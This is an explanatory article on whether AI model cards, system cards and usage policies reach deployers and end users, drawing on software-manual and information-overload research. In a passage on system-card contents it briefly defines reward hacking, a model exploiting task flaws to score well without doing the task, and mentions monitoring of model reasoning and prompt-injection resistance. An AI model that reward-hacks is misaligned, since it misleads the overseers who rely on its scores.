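# Do model cards and usage policies reach the people who deploy and use AI systems?

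## What are model cards and usage policies, and how long have they become?

A model card is a document in which the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model, the company or group that trained it, describes the model's intended uses, training, test results and limits. Leading AI companies usually release major new models with a system card, a longer report that covers safety tests and safeguards as well as abilities. A usage policy, sometimes called an acceptable use policy, contains the developer's rules on what people may and may not do with its models.

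The people who train a model are often not the ones who deploy it. A deployer, which some developers call an "operator", is a person or organisation that builds on a model or puts it to use, such as a software firm or a hospital. An end user is a person who uses the finished product or relies on its output. Deployers and end users did not run the developer's tests, so they depend on the developer to tell them where the model fails and which uses it prohibits. Model cards began as summaries of one or two pages for that purpose, but some system cards now run to more than 200 pages.

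### The 2019 proposal

Nine researchers, most of them at Google, proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018). Developers would release every trained model with "short (one to two page) records" of how well it works and for whom. The researchers presented the paper at a conference in January 2019, and later writers usually date the idea to that year.

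The proposal responded to failures that came to light only after companies had put their models into use. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and other researchers then showed that such systems made a disproportionate number of errors on darker-skinned women. The documentation that came with models, if any, gave buyers very little warning of such failures. Mitchell and colleagues pointed out that makers of electronic components ship datasheets that give a part's performance under different test conditions, and that machine learning had no such standard.

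"Model Cards for Model Reporting" suggested nine sections for a card. The first two cover basic details of the model (who made it, when, and which version) and its intended use. The third lists factors that might change its performance, such as the age of the people in a photograph or the equipment that recorded it. The next four cover the metrics, evaluation data, training data and results, and the last two cover ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. The results are the core of the card. Developers should report them separately for groups such as women or older people, and for combinations of groups, because a good average can hide very poor performance for one of them.

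The intended use section of a model card should let readers "quickly grasp what the model should and should not be used for". Its list of unsuitable uses is inspired by the warning labels on food and toys. One sample entry is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (a token is a word or part of a word).

Mitchell and colleagues hoped model cards would reach engineers comparing models, software developers building products on them, organisations deciding whether to adopt one, policymakers, and people affected by a model's output, who might use the card to seek a remedy. Their paper includes finished cards for two models, one that detects smiles and one that detects toxic comments. Because the paper proposed the format without studying readers, it left open whether one short document could serve all these people. A later review of the format, *"Model Cards for Model Reporting"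 in 2024* (2024), repeats a concern that such documents suit practitioners and regulators better than the people the models affect.

### Today's cards and policies

A smile detector does one thing, so its developer can list its uses in a few lines. Today's commercial large language models write text and code, answer questions and operate software for users. Developers therefore test them for many more kinds of failure, and for dangerous abilities such as helping with cyberattacks. Most of a system card consists of reports on those tests.

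Public promises also give companies a reason to publish these reports. Critics accused Google of breaking commitments to the US government and at an international summit when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a safety report (Fortune, 2025). Fortune used "system card" and "model card" as names for the same report, and companies also mix the terms. The introduction to xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), for example, refers to the document as "this model card".

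Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, still uses the older name, "model card". Its index page, *Model cards*, lists more than fifty cards, which the company describes as "simple, structured overviews". A current example is the card for Gemini 4 Argon, last updated on 13 October 2026. The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) identifies its intended readers as developers who build their own applications on the model.

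OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, is a current example of the longer form. On the web, each section has its own page. The card begins with a change log, a safety overview and sections on training and on OpenAI's internal use of the models. It then assesses the models' biological and chemical, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities at length, before describing the safeguards.

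Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a usage policy for its models in general, whereas a model card covers a particular release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the policy in a single sentence, saying that it sets out prohibited uses and requirements for uses in high-risk and other specific scenarios. The policy's rules are addressed to people, but Anthropic also tests how its models respond to requests that touch on areas within the policy.

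### One model from developer to end user

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users. Organisations have to apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards.

According to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, people can either subscribe to Anthropic's own Claude applications or write software that calls the model through Anthropic's platform or the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. When people use Anthropic's own applications, Anthropic is both the developer and the deployer. If a software firm rents the model through Amazon and builds an assistant for laboratory technicians, Anthropic is the developer, the firm is the deployer and the technicians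 are the end users.

The product page is written for the firm as a buyer. It has prices, test scores and descriptions of suitable work, along with advice to start with a different model, Claude Opus 5.5, for most everyday tasks. Anthropic refers the reader to the system card for safety results.

System cards are written for several kinds of reader. In the September card for Fable 5.1, for example, Anthropic judges the model against its own thresholds for catastrophic risk and mentions the Californian and European rules that its compliance framework covers. Those pages are more useful to regulators and safety researchers than to a firm deploying the model, which has more use for the pages on how well the model handles office work or questions about health.

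The usage policy matters to the firm because the firm decides what the assistant is for, and uses in high-risk areas may have extra requirements. It also matters to anyone who subscribes to Claude directly. The technicians use the firm's assistant and may never visit Anthropic's website, so they depend on the firm to tell them what they need to know.

According to the product page, Fable's safeguards flag many queries about biology. In most Claude applications, another model automatically answers flagged queries, but customers who call Fable from their own software have to configure this fallback themselves. If this firm misses that instruction, it could give people whose work is biology an assistant without the fallback.

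### Four steps between a document and a reader

A document reaches someone if that person finds it, opens it, understands it and acts on it. In the example, an engineer at the firm has to find the product page, open it and read as far as the instruction about fallbacks, which is in the answers to common questions near the end. The engineer then has to realise that the automatic arrangement in "most Claude applications" does not extend to the firm's own software, and change the settings. If the engineer misses any of these steps, the technicians' assistant stays the same.

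Evidence about one step does not establish whether the others happened. Page views show only that people opened the document. A quiz can show that readers understood the text, but they can pass it without changing what they do. Someone may also follow a rule without having opened the document, because a colleague mentioned it or the software enforces it. The document has not reached that person, even though the rule has had an effect.

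Even after finding the right model card, a reader can have trouble finding the right passage. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) examined the documentation of five leading models and 100 cards from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, and found 947 different section names. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of these names, and licence terms appeared under eight. Someone who searches every card for "intended use" will therefore miss much of what developers wrote on the subject.

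Sometimes the passage is in another document. Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 3.7 Flash has a heading for acceptable usage, but under it Google only refers readers to the card for an earlier model, Gemini 3.6 Flash. It does the same for further information on known limitations. This keeps the newer card short, but anyone who wants the rules has to look up a second document.

### How long the cards are

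Most model cards are still short. For *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected data on the 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face, including the full text of their cards. Only 67% of the models had a card, so people deploying or using the other third had none to read.

Among the roughly 1.25 million cards, the median length was about 238 words, less than a printed page. The mean was about 436 words because a few cards are very long. The longest has about 2.8 million words, and the shortest has 11 characters. These figures weight every model equally, regardless of downloads, so they describe what developers write rather than the cards a typical deployer sees. Length is also a poor guide to content, and Mamirov and colleagues found safety information thin or missing in many of the 100 cards they examined.

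Laufer and colleagues found that model cards get shorter as developers build on one another's models, and contain more template and automatically generated text. A developer often trains an existing model further for a narrower purpose, which is called fine-tuning, and someone else may then adapt the result again. Further training can change how a model behaves, so this trend is awkward for deployers. An AI governance expert warned in Fortune that fine-tuned versions can differ markedly from the original model.

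System cards, by contrast, have grown longer. *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026), a training exercise for software testers from Workroom Productions, lists the assessment in Anthropic's June 2024 card for Claude 3.5 as six pages long. By July 2025, a joint card for Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models had 122 pages, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). The card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 later that year had 147 pages, and the card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 had more than 200.

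The comparison is rough because the figure for Claude 3.5 counts only the assessment, and some of the later cards cover two models. Growth has also been uneven, with the card for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 at 319 pages and its successor in September at about 210. Even the shortest of these later cards is about twenty times as long as the 2024 assessment.

The page counts by section show what fills two of these cards.

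| Part of the card | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Front matter and introduction | 9 | 13 |
| Tests under Anthropic's policy on catastrophic risk | 25 | 31 |
| Cybersecurity | 14 | 14 |
| Safeguards and harmful requests | 9 | 18 |
| Safety when the model acts as an agent | 7 | 13 |
| Alignment, honesty and reward hacking | 74 | 49 |
| Model welfare | 9 | 27 |
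| General capabilities | none | 40 |
| Appendix | none | 5 |
| Total | 147 | 210 |

Alignment here means whether the model behaves as its developer intends. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in a task to earn a high score without doing the task properly, and model welfare concerns the model's own apparent preferences and distress. The main alignment section of the Sonnet 4.5 card took up 65 pages, or 44% of the card, including 26 pages on attempts to examine the model's internal workings. Those 26 pages were longer than any other full section. These are serious research subjects, but a firm building a laboratory assistant can do little with most of the findings.

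Hallucinations, the false statements that a model presents as fact, matter to almost every deployer. In the September card, the subsection on factual hallucinations starts on page 122 and the next subsection starts on page 123. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), also from September, devotes a similarly small share of its pages to them. Its section on hallucinations starts on page 19, and pages 20 to 70 cover alignment and monitorability, which is whether people can detect misbehaviour by reading the model's written reasoning.

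Parts of the rest can still be useful to deployers. For example, both cards include results on health questions, and the capabilities section of Anthropic's card also covers office and legal work. But a deployer has to find these parts in a document that serves several other purposes.

Anthropic's newest card seems to be organized like September's. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who regularly reviews these cards, follows its section numbers in Mowshowitz (2026), *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, and the topics run in the same order, from catastrophic risk through cybersecurity and safeguards to alignment. He found no meaningful difference between its account of training and earlier ones. After so many system cards, he writes, he concentrates on what is new, which a deployer reading a card for the first time cannot do.

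Developers who keep their cards short face different criticism. When Google did publish a card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, an AI governance expert called it "meager". Fortune reported that safety experts also criticized Meta's card for Llama 4, which was similar in length and detail. The experts wanted evidence they could use to check a company's claims, and that takes more pages than a warning to a user. A company that responds by adding test results to its only card makes the card harder for everyone else to read.

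### How long they take to read

A rough estimate of reading time is the number of pages times the words per page, divided by the reader's speed in words per minute. The September card for Fable 5.1 has about 391,600 characters. At six characters a word, counting spaces, that is some 65,000 words, or a little over 300 a page. A reasonable assumption for an adult reading ordinary prose is 250 words a minute.

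The median card on Hugging Face then takes 238 ÷ 250 minutes, or just under one minute, to read. A 200-page system card takes 200 × 300 ÷ 250 = 240 minutes, or four hours. People read technical prose more slowly. At 150 words a minute, the median card takes about a minute and a half, and the system card takes 6 hours and 40 minutes. These estimates don't include time for studying charts or looking up terms.

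These figures are relevant to whether people open and understand a card, but they measure only how long a full reading would take. They don't show how many people read a system card in full, and hardly anyone needs to. Anthropic's September card starts with a four-page executive summary that takes about five minutes to read. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card begins with a list of seven points about safety, and OpenAI has also put an overview on a separate web page. A deployer can also search for a keyword, provided the developer used the same word.

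A summary helps deployers only as far as it covers their concerns. The seven points in OpenAI's overview cover topics such as cyberattacks, resistance to manipulation and the monitoring of misbehaviour, but not hallucinations. The Workroom Productions exercise gives testers ten minutes to skim a card and pick out one thing of interest. Its author, James Lyndsay, warns them that there is "no realistic hope" of understanding a card in a few minutes. At 250 words a minute, a tester could read about eight of the 200 pages in ten minutes.

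Reading a card once is not always enough, because developers release new models and revise cards after publishing them. Anthropic released Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 within five months in 2026, each with a card. Under the same assumptions, reading the first two cards alone would take more than ten hours. The change log in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 shows corrections two days after release, including to figures labeled with the wrong model's name.

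OpenAI recorded six changes to the GPT-6 Astra card in its first month. On 22 September, nearly three weeks after publication, it replaced the model's scores on HealthBench, a set of health tests, because it had set up the original evaluation incorrectly. A hospital that read the card on the first day would have seen the wrong scores and would have had to open the card again to learn of the correction.

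## Why do people leave software manuals unread?

System cards take hours to read, which is an obvious reason to leave them unread, but researchers who studied office software found other reasons too. From the early 1980s, they watched people learn word processors and other programs, and many of those people started work without reading the manual. Most of this research concerns whether people open a document, but some also concerns whether they can find and understand the passage they need.

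### The paradox of the active user

The best-known explanation comes from John Carroll and Mary Beth Rosson, two researchers at IBM, in *The Paradox of the Active User* (1987). Offices were then replacing typewriters with word processors, and many employers assumed that staff needed formal training to use them. Rieman (1996), in *A Field Study of Exploratory Learning Strategies*, recalls an office where employees had to take two days of classes before using the word processor. All the secretaries there soon learned, without a class, to play a game that a repair person had hidden on a disk.

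Carroll and his colleagues at IBM watched newcomers try to learn office systems without coaching. According to Rieman's summary, most were willing and able to learn by exploring, but they often made serious errors that they could not undo, even with a basic manual or tutorial. Carroll and Rosson described learners who skipped explanations and tried commands before they had finished reading about them, and traced this behaviour to two biases.

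Production bias is people's preference for getting on with their task over stopping to learn about the tool. The paradox is that this preference keeps them from learning how to work faster. For a secretary with a letter to type, wanting to finish it helps with learning up to a point, because it provides something definite to try and a visible result when it works. But reading the manual seems to take time away from the letter, so the secretary learns just enough to produce it, even if another hour of reading would save much more time over the following months.

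Assimilation bias is people's habit of using what they know about old tools to understand new ones. Someone who can use a typewriter can treat a word processor as a better typewriter and start typing almost at once. The comparison fails where the machines differ. On a typewriter, the space bar moves past a letter without changing it, but on a word processor it inserts a space or, in some modes, erases the letter. Users may also miss functions that typewriters never had. A typist who retypes the same heading on every page may not suspect that the program can repeat it automatically, and so has no reason to look this up in the manual.

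Carroll and Rosson argued that the two biases strengthen each other. People in a hurry guess from what they know of an old tool because that is quicker than reading about a new one. The guess is often good enough to produce a result, which leaves them with even less reason to open the manual. When the guess is wrong, they may misinterpret what has happened on the screen and lose time trying to fix the mistake, which makes them feel more pressure to get back to work.

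These habits persist after the first few weeks. Carroll and Rosson noted that experienced users tended to settle at a mediocre level of skill, repeating the procedures they knew even when the program offered faster ones. Trial and error with the "styles" feature in Microsoft Word, for example, had led a computer scientist in Rieman's study to use the program inefficiently.

Carroll and Rosson saw both biases as normal parts of learning, so they looked for designs that would accommodate them. One such design was a shorter manual, and Carroll, Smith-Kerker and colleagues (1987) found that people learned more efficiently from it.

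Carroll and Rosson described a tendency to skip manuals, but a stronger version of the argument has become popular among designers and technical writers. Johnson (2007), in *User Paradox with Not Reading User Manuals*, repeats a summary of the IBM research that begins, "Users never read manuals but start using the software immediately." A 1984 survey by Rosson, reported by Rieman, contradicts the word "never". Rosson asked 121 users of a text editor about their most important resource for learning it, and the manual came first with 46.9%, ahead of experimenting (21.2%) and help from other users (17.7%).

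### Later studies of manual use

By the 2000s, most office workers had used computers for years, and much of the documentation had moved onto the screen. For *Why don't people read the manual?*, Novick and Ward (2006) interviewed 25 computer users from varied backgrounds about how they solved software problems at work. These users avoided both printed manuals and online help. Few had printed manuals for the programs they used most, and none complained about lacking them. They were more likely to consult online help than printed manuals, but just as likely to report asking a colleague or experimenting.

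Because people can misreport their own habits, Novick, Elizalde and Bean (2007) combined 40 interviews with 11 workplace observations in *Toward a more accurate view of when and how people seek help*. They confirmed that people used printed and online help very little. The people they observed had trouble using a program every 75 minutes on average, and usually gave up or found an answer after about a minute of searching.

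At that rate, someone who works at a computer for eight hours runs into six or seven problems and spends a total of six or seven minutes looking for solutions. In one minute, a person can read the median model card on Hugging Face, but not quite one page of a long system card.

*Life is too short to RTFM* (Blackler, Gomez and colleagues, 2016) is a study of household and personal products. ("RTFM" is an old, impatient reply to people who ask questions that the manual answers.) It draws on questionnaires collected from 170 people over seven years and on two six-month studies in which a total of 15 people kept diaries and gave interviews.

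Most people did not read manuals or use all the features of products they owned and used regularly. Men were more likely than women to do both. Younger people were less likely to use manuals than middle-aged and older people, and more educated people were also less likely to read them. Having to consult a manual appeared to cause negative feelings.

The result on education gives reason not to assume that highly qualified people will read the instructions. It does not show that the same people would skip the documents for a system they use at work, where a mistake may have worse consequences than one with a household appliance.

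### Reasons for leaving a manual closed

The reasons people gave in these studies concern different steps between a document and its reader. Lack of time stops people from opening a manual or makes them give up soon after opening it. One participant in Rieman's study, a computer scientist learning a new word processor, would try briefly to solve a problem and then return to the work. "If I can't find a feature fast, I'm just going to forget it," the participant said. If the problem came up again on another day, the participant would spend a few more minutes on it. Another participant disliked reading through manuals for answers and preferred a personal demonstration.

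Other people open the help system but can't find the right passage. The users Novick and Ward interviewed had particular trouble thinking of useful search terms. For *Exploring the Persistent Problem of User Assistance*, Martin, Ivory and colleagues (2005) surveyed 107 computer users in the Seattle area and found that 47% sometimes had difficulty locating information in a help system quickly and easily.

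To search a manual well, people need to know what the software's makers call the thing they want. Rieman describes a laboratory test in which people had to make a graph from a spreadsheet in an unfamiliar program. A few did not realise the program could plot the data for them, so they ignored the graph menus and looked for drawing tools. Someone with this misunderstanding would probably look up "drawing" in the manual and miss the chapter on graphs. Manuals often use the same vocabulary as the software, so they may not help someone the menus have already confused. Rieman suggests this may be one reason some users preferred guidebooks by outside authors.

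The name of the help system can also put people off. *Helping Users to Use Help* (Rosenbaum, Kantner and Dworman, 2005) describes a single anecdote from a workshop for designers and technical writers. Server logs for one product showed that nobody used its "Help" tab. After the product team renamed it "Can't Find It?", the tab received significant use. Rosenbaum and colleagues suggest that people must admit defeat to click on "Help", when they may only want a small piece of advice.

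Once people have found the passage, it may have too much or too little technical detail for them. Novick and Ward's interviewees were disappointed in the level of explanation, and 47% of the users Martin and colleagues surveyed could only sometimes understand the help they found. *Supporting novice application users in learning by trial and error* (Andrade, 2009) points out that the right level differs between users, so simplifying everything would not satisfy everyone.

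In a companion paper, *What users say they want in documentation*, Novick and Ward (2006) report that users wanted complete, correct documentation that was also easy to navigate. These wishes can conflict, because the more situations a manual covers, the harder it is for a reader to find the one that applies.

For many people, asking someone is easier than reading the manual. Elizalde (2008), in *The role of help resources in users' solution patterns*, found that most users had more difficulty with documentation than with starting the task over or asking a colleague. A colleague can look at the screen, work out what the person is trying to do and explain only what they need.

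Asking for help instead of reading the manual depends on having a suitable colleague nearby. In Rieman's study, a faculty member whose department had responsive support staff would "always!" ask for help. Two participants who usually knew their software better than anyone around them had to phone the manufacturers. The colleague who answers may be the one person in the office who reads the manual. Rosenbaum and colleagues suggested, as a question for research, that frequent users of help systems may become the support people for those around them.

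A better index helps people who can't find the passage they need, and clearer explanations help people who find it but can't follow it. Neither is much help to someone who never opens the manual because a colleague can answer in a minute.

### Information overload

Some readers have the opposite problem, in that they open a document and get more than they can use. Information overload is the state in which more information makes a person's decisions worse, because it exceeds what they can process in the time they have. Eppler and Mengis (2003), in *A Framework for Information Overload Research in Organizations*, reviewed 97 articles on the subject from accounting, marketing, information systems and organisation science. They give the classic definition as an inequality:

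information processing requirements > information processing capacity

Requirements and capacity can both be measured in time. If a manager has one hour to choose between two products but needs four hours to work through the documents about them, the requirements exceed the capacity by three hours.

Many researchers in this field believe that more information improves decisions up to a point and then makes them worse, following an inverted U. A buyer who knows nothing about two products can only guess, and the first few facts improve the choice. Beyond some point, more facts confuse the buyer and make it harder to set priorities and recall earlier facts, so the choice gets worse.

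Eppler and Mengis trace the curve to work by Schroder, Driver and Streufert in the 1960s. In an early experiment, Streufert and Schroder (1965) had groups play a tactical game about invading an island, and varied how much information each group received. They counted how many of a group's decisions built on one another. The number rose with the amount of information, peaked and then fell. Groups whose members had scored high on tests of abstract thinking connected more decisions than low-scoring groups, but both peaked at the same amount of information.

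This experiment is weaker evidence for the curve than it may seem, because a group can connect many decisions and still make bad ones. Consumer researchers came closer to measuring the quality of decisions. In the 1970s, Jacoby and colleagues asked shoppers to choose between brands of everyday goods, and varied the number of brands and the amount of information about each. They concluded that too much information led to poorer choices.

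Russo (1974) disputed their analysis, partly because a shopper choosing at random would pick the best of four brands a quarter of the time, but the best of 16 only about 6% of the time. A drop in correct choices therefore doesn't prove that shoppers were confused. Other researchers also challenged the curve, although Eppler and Mengis consider it "finally confirmed".

Later work suggests that the curve appears only under some conditions. Hahn, Lawson and Lee (1992) found that more information kept improving people's decisions when they were under no time pressure, but that the quality of decisions rose and then fell when time was short. Iselin (1996), who studied financial decisions, argued that relevant facts help up to a point, whereas irrelevant ones do harm from the start because filtering them out takes effort.

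A long document therefore does not overload every reader. An engineer with a free afternoon may benefit from all of it, though one with ten minutes may do better with a single page. However, the researchers in these experiments gave the information to people who had agreed to take part. The results help show whether people can understand and act on information, but we can learn little from them about whether anyone would have opened a document on their own.

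### Choosing not to read

A manual cannot overload someone who never opens it. That person may have decided, reasonably, that reading is not worth the time. Reading in advance saves time on average if

p × L > C

where p is the chance that reading will prevent a problem, L is the time the problem would otherwise cost and C is the time spent reading. Suppose that a manual takes two hours to read and gives its reader a one in ten chance of avoiding a problem that would cost five hours. The expected saving is 0.1 × 300 = 30 minutes, for 120 minutes of reading.

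Reading the manual in advance looks even less worthwhile if the person can look up the answer when the problem occurs. If looking it up takes 15 minutes, reading beforehand saves an average of only 0.1 × 15 = 1.5 minutes.

Some of the people in Rieman's study reasoned in a similar way. One described a "cost/benefit analysis" of whether to keep exploring a program that had made a poor first impression. Another looked at tutorial examples only to see what the software could do, and put off learning the details until a task required them. A participant who had opened the online help but could not use what it contained complained of something closer to overload: "You ask it for help, and it tells you everything in the universe."

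People can reason about whether to read a manual and still choose wrongly, because they have to estimate p and L, and someone who has not read the manual may not know which problems it would prevent. Those who use a program every day can lose far more over the years than they saved by skipping the manual, which is the long-term loss that Carroll and Rosson described. But skipping the manual is sensible for a program that someone will use only once, so "real humans are irrational", the conclusion of the summary that Johnson quotes, is too sweeping.

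Overload and choice also have different remedies. Cutting irrelevant pages helps a reader who has too much to process, but a person who expects to gain nothing from a document probably won't read the shorter version either, unless it is so short that reading it takes almost no effort.

### When people turn to the manual

Rieman's study is the most detailed account of when people do read manuals. Fourteen people, including secretaries, scientists, financial analysts and computer scientists, kept a diary for one ordinary working week. Whenever they learned something new about their computer or other equipment, or tried to solve a problem and failed, they filled in a slip describing the problem and the methods they had used. Rieman went through the diary with them at the end of each day and later interviewed all 14.

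They reported 60 such events involving computers. Many people used more than one method for the same problem, so the first column of numbers adds up to more than 60.

| Method | Events in which people used it | Events in which they used nothing else |
|---|---|---|
| Trying things out | 37 | 9 |
| Reading the printed manual | 26 | 8 |
| Asking someone | 16 | 9 |
| Using online help | 9 | 0 |

People opened a printed manual in 43% of the events. In 17 of those 26 cases they also tried things out, going back and forth between the page and the program. In the interviews, most participants said they would start by trying things out if they got stuck in a program they already knew. Three said they would look in the printed manual first, and seven said they would do so second.

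They treated new software in much the same way. Eight of the 14 mentioned using the manual, but generally to support another method, such as exploring the program or watching a demonstration. Only three said they would sometimes start by reading the manual in depth. All three were highly experienced computer scientists, who usually did this for complex new applications such as a programming environment. Another participant's view was more typical: "I only use the user's guide when I want to do something specific." Rieman calls this a "just-in-time" approach to learning.

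The study was small, and the participants were well-educated volunteers, most of whom had manuals and knowledgeable colleagues close at hand. None had access to the World Wide Web. Rieman cautioned that the results might not apply to people who work at home or in very small offices. The diaries depended on people reporting their own behaviour, although the daily meetings helped fill gaps.

Larger surveys also show that most people consult documentation at some point. Van Loggem (2014), in *'Nobody reads the documentation'*, collected results from earlier studies of software, cars and other products. The share of people who had ever consulted the documentation ranged from 57% to 99%. The highest figure came from a survey of 400 people about the printed manual of a major word processor; 65% of them had also used its online help. Van Loggem left out two studies with much lower rates because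 they covered only moments when people were frustrated with their computers. Many of those frustrations came from network failures and similar problems, for which a manual would have been little help.

These percentages are high partly because someone who opened a manual once, years ago, counts the same as someone who opens it every day. To compare documentation with other sources of information, van Loggem gave 69 students and 30 professionals at a scientific software company an imaginary budget. They could spend it on six sources in each of four situations, such as solving a problem or learning a procedure.

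All the professionals and 85% of the students spent something on manuals or help systems. But documentation, including books from shops, made up only 40% of the professionals' spending and 26% of the students'. Both groups spent the most on searching online, followed by asking somebody. Martin and colleagues had found a similar preference in Seattle, where 68% of users turned to the internet when they had a problem.

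Van Loggem's professionals were better educated than the students and more willing to use documentation, whereas Blackler and colleagues found that more educated people read manuals less. They also found that older people used manuals more, and the professionals were older than the students, so the two results may be compatible. The professionals were asked about software, in an office where people develop specialised scientific programs, and may have more reason to consult documentation for it than for a household product. Neither result justifies a general rule about how education affects whether people read manuals.

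The surveys and the workplace observations can also both be accurate. Someone who opens a manual three times a year will truthfully say in a survey that they use it, but an observer who visits for a day will probably not see them do so. Novick and colleagues concluded that observation gives a more reliable view of how people solve problems than interviews do, and probably than surveys. Their figures are therefore a better guide to how often people consult documentation, while the surveys are better evidence that most people are willing to consult it.

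People rarely read a software manual in advance, but they do consult one when they get stuck. Even then, it is often not their first choice. Lewis and Rieman (1993) told software designers in *Task-Centered User Interface Design* that people who can't work out a system will usually turn to a manual or another person, but would rather not, and may well fail to find the answer.

People also have to notice that they need help before they look for it. Novick and colleagues found that participants lost much more time when they used a less effective method because they did not know a direct one existed. Their method worked, so they had no reason to look for help.

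## How does AI disclosure differ from a product manual?

People who open a software manual usually know they are stuck on a task. This habit carries over only partly to model cards and usage policies because they serve different purposes and describe a different kind of product. Most of the differences give people even less reason to open the document or make it less useful once they do. A few have the opposite effect. For example, an AI product can enforce its own rules.

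### Reports of tests instead of instructions

A word processor's manual explains how to do things like number the pages of a letter, while OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the safety work the company did before releasing the model. In the card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that resistance to malicious instructions hidden in outside material rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. That result may interest a firm whose assistant reads customers' emails, but it doesn't help an employee who can't get the assistant to lay out a table properly.

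Smaller developers also write mostly about how good their models are. In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) examined how well ten model cards meet the demands of 26 guidelines on AI and ethics. Earlier studies had praised five of the cards, and the other five were for models trending on Hugging Face. All ten covered the quality of the model's data, training or results. Overall, developers concentrated on capabilities and reliability and neglected matters such as fairness and the user's autonomy.

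Developers publish instructions separately from model cards and usage policies. Anthropic, for example, has user guides and release notes for people who are starting to build on Claude. These are the counterpart of a product manual, and an engineer with a broken program will probably look there first.

People in Rieman's diary study usually opened a manual because they had a specific problem to solve. A model card rarely solves such problems, so production bias makes people even less likely to read one than to read a manual. The main exception is people choosing between models, who have a reason to compare test results before starting work. Many organisations make that choice once, without involving the people who later use the model.

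### No fixed list of tasks

A word processor's manual can have an entry for each command because the number of commands is limited, but no document can list everything a general-purpose model can be used for. On 29 September 2026, 26 days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI added an appendix about "dots", always-on agents that run on the model and are "built to handle everything".

Developers learn of some uses for their models only after those uses are under way. Anthropic regularly updates its usage policy and classifiers (programs that detect prohibited content) based on how people use its models.

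A deployer might struggle to find guidance on using a model for investment decisions, for example. In *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026), language models read a startup's pitch and a profile of its founder, then decided whether to invest and how much. A fund that wanted to use a model this way could search a 200-page model card for "venture capital" and find nothing. Its staff would have to judge whether results on other kinds of office work applied to theirs.

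A model card can't list problems that nobody has anticipated, so reading it is less likely to prevent a problem than reading a product manual. That makes skipping it more reasonable than skipping a manual. Usage policies are less limited in this way because a rule against fraud covers every kind of fraud, including kinds nobody has thought of yet.

### Behaviour that the developer has to discover

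The programmers of a word processor decide what each command should do, although bugs sometimes make it behave differently. The developer of a language model has to find out what the model does after training it. James Lyndsay, in the Workroom Productions exercise for testers, explains that some aspects of a model are emergent, meaning they appear without anyone designing them. That is why model cards include the results of exploring the model as well as testing it.

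Disclosed test results sometimes conflict. When OpenAI updated ChatGPT in August 2026, it tested the new version of GPT-5.6 Sol in long simulated conversations with difficult users. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that the model did significantly worse than its predecessor in conversations about self-harm, but that online experiments showed no increase in undesirable responses. OpenAI released the update and said it would investigate the disparity. A charity considering the model for a counselling service could read this passage carefully and still not know whether the problem was real.

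OpenAI's tests for factual errors have a similar limitation. The company chose prompts that were especially likely to cause mistakes, and it warns that the results do not reflect how often errors occur in ordinary use, so deployers can't use them to estimate how many mistakes to expect. The tests are useful for comparing models, and OpenAI found that the new Sol cut the rate of factual errors by roughly 60%.

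The missing information affects whether people can act on a model card more than whether they open it. Deployers have to try a model on examples of a particular job to learn how it will handle that job. The card can suggest what to test, but deployers who must run the tests anyway may see little point in reading it first.

### Cards that no longer match the model

A printed manual described the program on the disk in the same box. A company that serves a model over the internet can change it at any time and keep the same name, so customers may not know it has changed.

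The August update left two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol in use. People using ChatGPT for ordinary chats got the August version, while those using OpenAI's Codex and ChatGPT Work still had the July version. To choose the right model card, a user had to know that the name referred to both versions.

Information about one model can also be spread across several documents. OpenAI put details of GPT-6 Luna in an appendix to the GPT-6 Astra card, and its *Deployment safety* page lists an October update covering Luna and a further addendum dated 29 October.

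Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, checked what nine developers and seven companies that host models disclose about changes to deployed models. Seven of the nine developers published numerical safety results. None gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests was the one in the safety report. Only two clearly marked changes relevant to safety in their release notes. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for 19 months while the model behind it changed across ten documented releases.

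*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reviewed 13 companies' public documentation and found no company that fully connected its safety tests to the system it served. Usage policies had the same problem, since every developer applied its policy to the whole service instead of to a particular version. One person scored the companies, although a co-author then checked the evidence for the scores.

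Facchini's audit is better evidence that a model behaves differently from its card than missing links of this kind, which do not prove it. In September 2025, Facchini tested four models on the investment task. A year later, their providers had retired two and withdrawn a third from the service used in the audit. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available under the same dated name, so Facchini sent it the same 5,400 requests.

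In 2025, GPT-4.1 offered founders from elite universities about €17,000 more on average than other founders with the same pitch. In 2026 the gap was about €13,000, and a preference for founders with French names over those with white American names had disappeared. A third run five weeks later produced no detectable change from the second, which makes random variation a less likely explanation for the changes since 2025.

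Facchini compared nine effects. Together they changed by more than chance would explain, but no single change passed the strictest test. The results also can't show whether OpenAI altered the model itself or something around it, such as a safety filter.

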